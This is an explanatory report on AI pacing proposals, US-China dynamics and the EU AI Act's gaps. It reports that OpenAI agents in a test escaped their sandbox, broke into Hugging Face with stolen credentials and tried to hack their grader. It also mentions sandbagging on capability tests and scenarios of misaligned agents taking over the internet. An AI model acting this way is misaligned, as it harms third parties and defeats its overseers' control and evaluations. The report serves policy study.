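# Why no international agreement limits the speed of AI development, and what one that includes China would need

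## Frontier AI, its developers and the calls to slow down

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that their developers have not yet released. A small number of companies in the United States and China build these models, which are improving quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In 2026 some of the people developing these models asked governments to help with "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, without necessarily stopping it. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to do this.

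### How developers build a frontier model

A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer feeds it trillions of fragments of text (tokens). The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Pretraining takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips.

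Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text then needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pretraining produces a model that can do little more than continue a text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader (usually another program) scores each attempt, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. Post-training gives a model much of its skill as an agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

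Anthropic, which wants the United States to keep its lead in chips, calls compute "the most important ingredient" of frontier models. Training methods also matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and scores 126 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, took a fifth as much compute and scores 146. Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, may have taken more than a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 for nearly the same score, though Epoch AI marks the Grok figure as speculative.

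The name for such gains is algorithmic progress: improvement in methods that lets a developer reach a given capability with less compute. Multiply training compute by that gain and the result is effective compute. If new methods halve the compute that a given result requires, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is worth 2 × 10²⁵ in the old terms. A government that restricts chips therefore gets hold of only one of the two factors. (Some of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency may also come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. More on that accusation below.)

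People still do much of the research behind frontier AI. They propose changes, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do this research and produce more capable systems, which then do more of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the first generation takes twelve months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit within two years. This calculation ignores the limits on real development, above all the chips and time that experiments require, and nobody knows how much those limits would slow it.

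### The developers and the distance between them

The main American developers are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI, also known as SpaceXAI (Grok). In China they are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). The strongest American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's own service. The Chinese companies have released many of their models with open weights, which means that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, and the developer cannot take the release back.

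The broadest estimate of how far Chinese companies trail American ones comes from Epoch AI. Every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

A second figure, four months, is quoted more often, but it measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whatever country they come from. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this lag had averaged four months, or 8 index points, since January. It is not quite the same as China's lag, because OpenAI and Google have also published weights and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Four months also looks like the low end for a gap of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI itself compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight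 months apart. Presumably the frontier moves in jumps, and the lag in months depends on when the jumps happen.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, has measured the gap in cyberattack skills separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, puts two Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models of February. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain dozens of steps into one attack, it only matched a model from the previous November. AISI warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results, or assuming that open models will soon repeat the large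 jump that two closed models made in April.

Later tests support that caution. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The most recent estimate, dated 16 October 2026, comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings. It puts the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. This does not show that the lag has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

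By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index reported in April that the gap "has effectively closed" and that the two countries' models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", according to Business Today (2026). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7%. That figure compares scores at one date, and a small difference in score can take months to make up. (Epoch AI's 8 points are only about 5% of the top score at the time.) But Stanford and Epoch AI do disagree about who has led since 2025.

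For general capability, a gap of about half a year seems the fairest estimate. These comparisons all use models that outsiders could test, so they omit whatever the companies on either side keep in-house.

### The summer of 2026

Calls to pause AI go back at least to 2023, but until 2026 they came mostly from outside the leading companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI, and disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. The figure is Anthropic's own, and writing code is only one part of research, but it suggested that the early stage of recursive self-improvement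 had begun.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for much of the AI field. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to seal them off from the outside world. As Nolan recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the models found a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

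According to OpenAI's July account, the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August. The damage was slight, but no one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the barrier meant to stop them had failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI also temporarily paused some of its training.

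A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading American companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington for a way to slow AI. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web, and 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta respectively; and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

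The signatories asked for less than the headlines suggested. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", so that the means of slowing down are ready if needed. The blogger thezvi, who endorses the request, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that nobody is asking for a change of pace now. The request does not specify what rate of progress would be too fast, what event would trigger a slowdown, which body would decide or which countries would have to join. Nolan calls the language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political climate in Washington. The signatories cite "intense competitive pressure" as their reason for turning to government, since a company that slows down alone loses ground.

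### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went a good deal further than the letter. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His other reason was the Hugging Face attack, in which, he noted, the agents had also tried to hack into the grader that was scoring them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as the one in July, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. (Misaligned means that a system's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended.) This is a worry about a possible future and he offers it as one; the essay has no calculation behind the interval. An extra year or two, he argued, would let researchers greatly reduce the danger, because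 today's models are finally capable enough to be worth studying for it. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors from an organisation such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
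2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

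Only the second and third steps would require anyone to slow down. The first is meant to make it possible to check whether such a requirement is being followed. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The third step comes with a condition that made it hard to persuade Beijing to accept it. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that in the essay, Amodei also argues that the US government should keep China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them, and should act against smugglers and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

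Amodei has money at stake. His company competes with every other developer that such limits would bind, and The Decoder reports that it filed draft papers in June for a stock-market listing. A common limit could suit a company already near the front, and Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up "commercial advantage or the United States' lead". His stake is a reason to judge the plan on its terms and give his endorsement less weight, but it doesn't make his account of the risk wrong. Senior staff at rival companies had signed the July letter.

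### The refusals

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. On 13 September he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The next day he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). His administration had still imposed some restraints over the summer, when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full rollout of another. Those interventions limited who could use the models but did not stop the companies from developing new ones.

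On 8 September, before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). The same day, three US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of distilling American models on a vast scale; China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). After the essay appeared, Bessent told a House committee that the administration sought "the optimal growth rate" for AI and would not allow the large laboratories "regulatory capture", meaning rules that the biggest companies shape in their own favour (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

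On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Both objected to the containment of China. In the remarks quoted by ABC News, Guo did not say whether China would slow down if others did. Around the same time, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

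Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September on a channel for their governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, as of 10 November, Bessent planned for the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). But by then governments and companies had adopted many other laws, declarations and pledges on AI, most of them before anyone in power was talking about the pace of development. Do any of these limit how fast frontier AI may advance, and do the limits apply to everyone, including Chinese laboratories?

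## What counts as a limit on the speed of AI development

A speed limit is a rule that caps how fast AI capabilities, or the inputs that drive them, may grow in a given period. It must specify a quantity, a period and a maximum. For a quantity Q and a period of one year, the rule is Q(t + 1) / Q(t) ≤ g, where g is the maximum growth factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress as a difference in points, so a limit based on it would cap the points gained per year. A cap at half the pace since 2024 would be about 7 points a year.

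Choosing a maximum rate of AI progress is hard even for people who want one. Computer scientist Boaz Barak's approach to keeping humans in control of AI would need such a cap, but according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak knows no good way to set or implement it. Capping capability directly is also difficult because a developer learns how capable a model is only after training it. Proposals therefore tend to limit something earlier in the process, such as compute or the use of AI in research.

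About a week after the July letter, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft rules for the United States. The group defines pacing as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed", in one country or worldwide. This definition concerns arrival dates, not growth rates, but the two are closely related, since slower growth delays every later capability level. In both cases, the date that matters is when a developer has the model, which can be months before customers get it.

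### Rules that resemble a speed limit

A safety standard governs how a developer builds, tests or protects a model, and a release rule sets the conditions for releasing it to customers. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contains both. Developers would have to test their models, bring in an independent evaluator and secure their systems against theft, and the government could block a dangerous deployment. These measures would not slow a company that passes the tests quickly.

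The framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. The FLOP threshold only determines which models the rules cover, so a company that complies may train as large a model as it likes.

A red line bans a use or a capability, such as help with building biological weapons, but doesn't limit how fast developers approach it. On 30 November Altman wrote, "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people." That could become a red line if somebody specified the limits. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that OpenAI's post of the same day gives no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

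An incident report informs a government or another company of something that has already gone wrong. The recipient might slow down as a result, but the report doesn't require anyone to.

A full pause is the most extreme speed limit because it allows no growth at all. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow while people went on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today. Amodei (2026) wants a weaker limit, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

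### Caps on training compute

The simplest rule would be a fixed ceiling on the FLOP used in any one training run. Its main advantage is that chips and hours are comparatively easy to count. But the ceiling doesn't limit algorithmic progress. At a rate of 3x a year, that progress makes the largest permitted run three times as effective every year, so capabilities keep rising without anyone breaking the rule. Any ceiling that allowed GPT-4 would also have allowed DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model.

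Developers could also get round the ceiling on purpose. A company could split one large training run into several and combine the results, train on the outputs of a stronger model, or let the finished model use more compute on each answer, which involves no training. A regulator could deal with split runs by adding their compute together.

A cap on the *growth* of training compute can account for algorithmic progress if the regulator knows the rate of that progress. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic progress multiplies its effect by another 3x, so effective compute grows 15x a year. At half that pace, effective compute would take two years to grow 15x, which is √15, or about 3.9x, a year. (Pace is measured in logarithms here, so growth of 7.5x a year would still be about three-quarters of the original pace.) Algorithmic progress would still supply 3x of the 3.9x, so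 training compute could grow only about 1.3x a year.

If algorithmic progress is 6x a year, effective compute grows 30x a year, and half that pace is √30, or about 5.5x. New methods alone would exceed that, so training compute would have to shrink by about 9% a year. If compute grows by a factor c each year and methods improve by a factor a, halving the pace permits compute to grow by a factor of √(ca) / a, or √(c/a). This is below 1 whenever methods improve faster than compute grows.

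Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010, and the 5x used here is the top of that range. The 3x is based on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the cap if compute would otherwise grow 5x a year.

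| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Half the pace | Training compute under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 9x | 3.0x | grows 1.7x |
| 3x | 15x | 3.9x | grows 1.3x |
| 5.3x | 26x | 5.1x | shrinks 3% |
| 6x | 30x | 5.5x | shrinks 9% |

So a regulator relying on this estimate could not tell whether halving the pace of AI development would let developers train on two-thirds more compute next year than this year or require them to use slightly less.

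The 6x figure is an assumption, a little above the interval, but there is some reason to think progress has sped up since 2023. METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic from August to October and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Tech Trenches adds that METR traced around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was measuring capability at one company, which is different from algorithmic progress. Still, a number estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 looks like a poor basis for a cap in 2027. In a 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed that the pace of software progress might rise as much as tenfold once AI could do all AI research.

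The rule must also specify which year's pace it halves. If algorithmic progress jumps from 3x to 6x and the target stays at the old 3.9x, training compute has to shrink by about 35%, compared with 9% if the target is reset to half the new pace. The required cut could be smaller, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce new methods, so a tight cap on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. The calculation leaves out this effect because it treats the two as independent.

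### Dividing up a company's compute

The AI Futures Project's proposal avoids some of these problems by limiting all the compute that a company uses to improve its models, including experiments. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

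The safety research must be published because an auditor can't reliably tell it from capability research, and much research is both. A company that used the published 25% to make its models stronger would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with every competitor. The group still expects some of this research to advance capabilities, and its projections assume that the safety share does so as much as another 5% spent on capability research would. It would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

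The customer share also has a loophole. A developer could train on its customers' conversations, or buy training data from an outside firm that generated it with paid access to the developer's model. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither and that auditors inside each company check.

A regulator could then tighten or loosen the shares according to how fast capabilities were rising, measured with something like Epoch AI's index. Companies would have a reason to make unreleased models underperform on the tests. The group thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers pacing to a pause. If he is right, the regulator would not know when to adjust the shares,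 but the shares would still limit companies.

Raising the customer share to 100% turns this scheme into a pause. The group proposes this as a stopgap that needs almost no preparation, for use while the government sets up something better. Even then, companies might stockpile training data in advance, and their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

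The biggest question in the debate over pacing, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, is whether companies should be free to use AI to design better AI. The AI Futures Project suggests an age limit as an alternative to the compute shares. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. They could train a model of any size but could not immediately use it to develop its successor.

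The group projects that an age limit would allow faster progress than the compute shares at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, where it thinks the danger lies. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast should also see an age limit as a small burden, because if AI contributes little to research, researchers lose little by using last year's AI. An age limit also delays the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape the next model to serve its own goals.

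Amodei proposes a shorter version. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that in September he raised a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a subject for global discussions. In November he made it one of five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary with a detailed outline of the plan, describes a statutory waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones, probably with narrow exceptions for safety and security work. The responsible agency could extend the period substantially, as Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* also reports. Amodei likens the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic itself has adopted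 a wait of only 14 days.

In the earlier illustration, generations halve in length, starting from twelve months. If each new model has to wait 90 days before it can start on the next, the generations arrive at about months 12, 21, 27 and 31.5. Only two fit within the first two years, whereas without a wait there is no limit to how many fit, and after that there can never be more than about four a year. With a 14-day wait, four generations fit within two years, and the eventual ceiling is 26 a year.

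A waiting period therefore sets a minimum interval between generations of models, as long as developers need each generation to build the next. People and older models would keep working during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller than in the example. A government could instead set the interval directly by forbidding a company to start a new frontier training run until, say, a year after its last one.

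Either way, the rule limits the number of steps but not their size. A developer could put more compute and more new methods into each generation. It could also improve a model in small increments, none of them "significantly" more capable, or use an unfinished version before the clock starts. The exception for safety work also depends on who decides what qualifies. Under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the company decides which research is safety and which is capability. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model worked on. The AI Futures Project accepts that auditors would have to judge what counts as AI research, and would drop the exceptions if companies abused them.

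### Capability checkpoints

Under Amodei's last principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each. It would block the training or deployment of models that reached a threshold without those measures. He suggests CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, for this role and prefers this approach to caps on compute, according to Hot Air.

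This goes well beyond a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

A checkpoint slows AI development only when the required safeguards take longer to finish than the model. If they take a year longer, the developer has to wait a year. Because a checkpoint sets no maximum rate, it is at most a conditional speed limit, and one with weak requirements would be an ordinary safety standard.

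The same goes for the regime the AI Futures Project most prefers. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work over the coming period, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1% a month. That figure comes from an illustration in which regulation lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% at full speed to about 40%, while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about these numbers. A company with a strong case that its next step was safe could go as fast as it liked, which the group sees as the advantage, since slowing down is only a means to lower risk. It concedes that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could punish a company it disliked through a judgement nobody could prove biased. Compute shares are cruder but harder to abuse in this way.

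Developers can evade a checkpoint by gaming the evidence. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework for California's law and another "for real". Aditya Sinha argues in The New Indian Express that a checkpoint freezes the companies' ranking on the day it takes effect, because those behind have to clear it to catch up. Most forms of speed limit have this drawback.

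### Three hard cases

*A company delays a release while internal training continues.* Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei later said that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Such a delay may protect the public from misuse, but it does not limit development, because the company can still use the model in its own research and train the next one.

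Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, does delay development itself, although Anthropic can still do other research in the meantime. This is pacing but not a speed limit, because no rule requires Anthropic to wait. Anthropic will decide when its safety and security are good enough to go ahead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it may extend the delay.

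*A chip embargo slows only one side.* American export controls restrict an input that drives capabilities, so they meet part of the definition. But they restrict it for China, while the companies at the frontier are American and can keep buying chips. An embargo can widen the American lead without slowing progress at the frontier. This is why Sinha sees a tension in Amodei's September essay, which calls for the United States to slow down and increase its lead at the same time.

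A limit on American companies alone is also one-sided, but it does slow frontier development. The AI Futures Project argues that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods and would have less to copy. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. By this estimate, a national limit gains "at most a year or so". The group is confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, for which its members' median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030, but its members disagree about whether to start slowing down now.

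A developer that stopped training but automated its research would comply with any cap on training compute. Its AI agents could still propose new methods and test them in small experiments. If algorithmic progress continues at 6x a year, a developer that trained nothing large for twelve months could then run a training job of the old size and get a result that would previously have taken six times the compute, so the slowdown would only have postponed the jump. This is no longer far-fetched. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although more code does not mean proportionally more progress. A cap on training compute is by definition a speed limit, but it is likely to be a poor one if it leaves out research.

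### Five tests

Laws, treaties, pledges and diplomatic understandings can all affect the pace of AI without limiting it. These questions pick out the ones that would hold back the frontier in both countries:

1. Is the instrument binding? Somebody other than the developer must be able to enforce it. A company can withdraw a promise to slow down as soon as a rival pulls ahead, which is when the promise would matter most.
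2. Does it limit development rather than release? It has to reach training, or the research and internal use of AI that lead to the next model.
3. Does it apply alike to all frontier developers? When Anthropic called for a global pausing mechanism in June, it said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.
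4. Does it reach Chinese laboratories? A national law can treat every company in its territory alike and still fail here. Hot Air makes this complaint about Amodei's legislation, which would bind only American laboratories.
5. Can compliance be checked? Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles, which satellites could count. Sinha replies that a data centre training its successor looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. Without some way to tell the two apart, each government would have to take the other's word for it.

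## European law and the difference between selling a model and developing one

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets binding rules for frontier AI that apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones. It treats AI mainly as a product, so most duties begin when a developer first makes a model available in the EU. The law largely does not cover what the developer trains, tests and uses internally before then, which is the stage a speed limit would have to cover. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a separate treaty, has a similar gap and much weaker enforcement.

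### Which models carry the strictest duties

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Stricter duties apply to models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider (the Act's word for the company responsible for a model) can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

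Like the FLOP threshold in Anthropic's framework, the EU's threshold determines which rules apply but doesn't cap anything. It also misses some capable models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the threshold amount of compute, while training the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 took less than half of it. To apply the rules for models above the threshold to a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, the Commission would have to establish its capabilities some other way.

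Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold, when necessary, for developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. If algorithmic progress runs at 3x a year, the threshold should fall to a ninth of its present value, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within two years to keep catching models at a fixed level of capability. To catch only the models nearest the frontier, it should rise as the largest training runs grow. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points to the second aim, since it describes the class as the most advanced models at the time, built by "a handful of companies", plus any with an equivalent impact.

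Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models can skip the first two, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). None of these duties limits how fast a provider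 may develop its models.

### What brings a model under the Act

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the Union, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the Union. The definition of a provider in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* includes companies that supply a model "for payment or free of charge".

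The same article exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A further exemption, with no time limit, covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. The European Commission describes research and development before release as "not subject to this regulation". This makes sense for ordinary products, which can hurt few people while they are unfinished and in a laboratory. But a frontier model can do harm, and speed up the development of its successor, while still in the laboratory.

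The Act also exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". A company that built a system only for the Chinese or the French army would therefore be outside the Act. The word "exclusively" means that the exemption does not cover every dual-use product, but national security is difficult to separate from ordinary public security in practice, according to an analysis published by Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law.

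### Models that never leave the company

It is unsettled whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only in-house. Pistillo (2025) examines the question at length in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The question matters because internal use can last a long time (OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it) and the most consequential internal use is research on the next model.

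The main argument for coverage relies on a second trigger in Article 2, "putting into service". The Act defines this as supplying an AI system for first use to a customer or "for own use in the Union". If OpenAI gave its staff in Dublin a research agent based on an unreleased model, it would arguably be putting that agent into service. Pistillo finds three more grounds for coverage in the clauses on placing AI systems on the market, on organisations in the Union that use an AI system, and on systems whose output is used there. He concludes that internal deployment triggers the Act, except for systems built and used solely for scientific research, and that only the work before internal deployment is exempt.

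This reading works best for European offices. A laboratory that runs its research agents in San Francisco or Hangzhou isn't using them in the Union. A lawyer could argue that their output reaches Europe inside the next product, but that would be a very broad reading of the clause. The definitions also don't match, because "putting into service" refers to AI systems, meaning finished applications, while the systemic-risk duties apply to providers of models. And the scientific exemption, which Pistillo treats as particularly complex, might cover the agents that matter most, unless improving a commercial model doesn't count as science.

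The preamble contains better support for coverage. Recital 97 exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But a recital guides the interpretation of a law and can't create a duty that the articles lack, and the word "relevant" doesn't specify which obligations apply. The case for coverage seems reasonable for internal use in the EU but weak for internal use elsewhere, where the frontier laboratories do most of their work.

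The law is clearer when a developer does bring a systemic-risk model to the EU market. According to Pistillo, the developer's duties then cover the model's whole life, including development before release. OpenAI or Alibaba could not wait until release to start assessing the risks. It is less clear what a company must do during development. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, had promised to explain this, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation in the official guidelines. Because the duties depend on an eventual release, they do little to constrain a developer that intends to keep its model to itself.

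Legislators can close this gap. California's Senate Bill 53, as Pistillo notes, explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models.

### The Commission's powers and its first four months

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (the interface through which other software uses the model) or to the source code.

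Article 93 contains the closest thing to a stop order. It lets the Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, once its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A company that refuses can be fined. But the article doesn't mention training. The Commission might argue that slowing work on a successor would reduce the risk, and the company would reply that the successor is still in development and therefore exempt.

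Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company that expects to earn far more by staying ahead may accept that fine, so losing access to European customers is probably the more serious threat.

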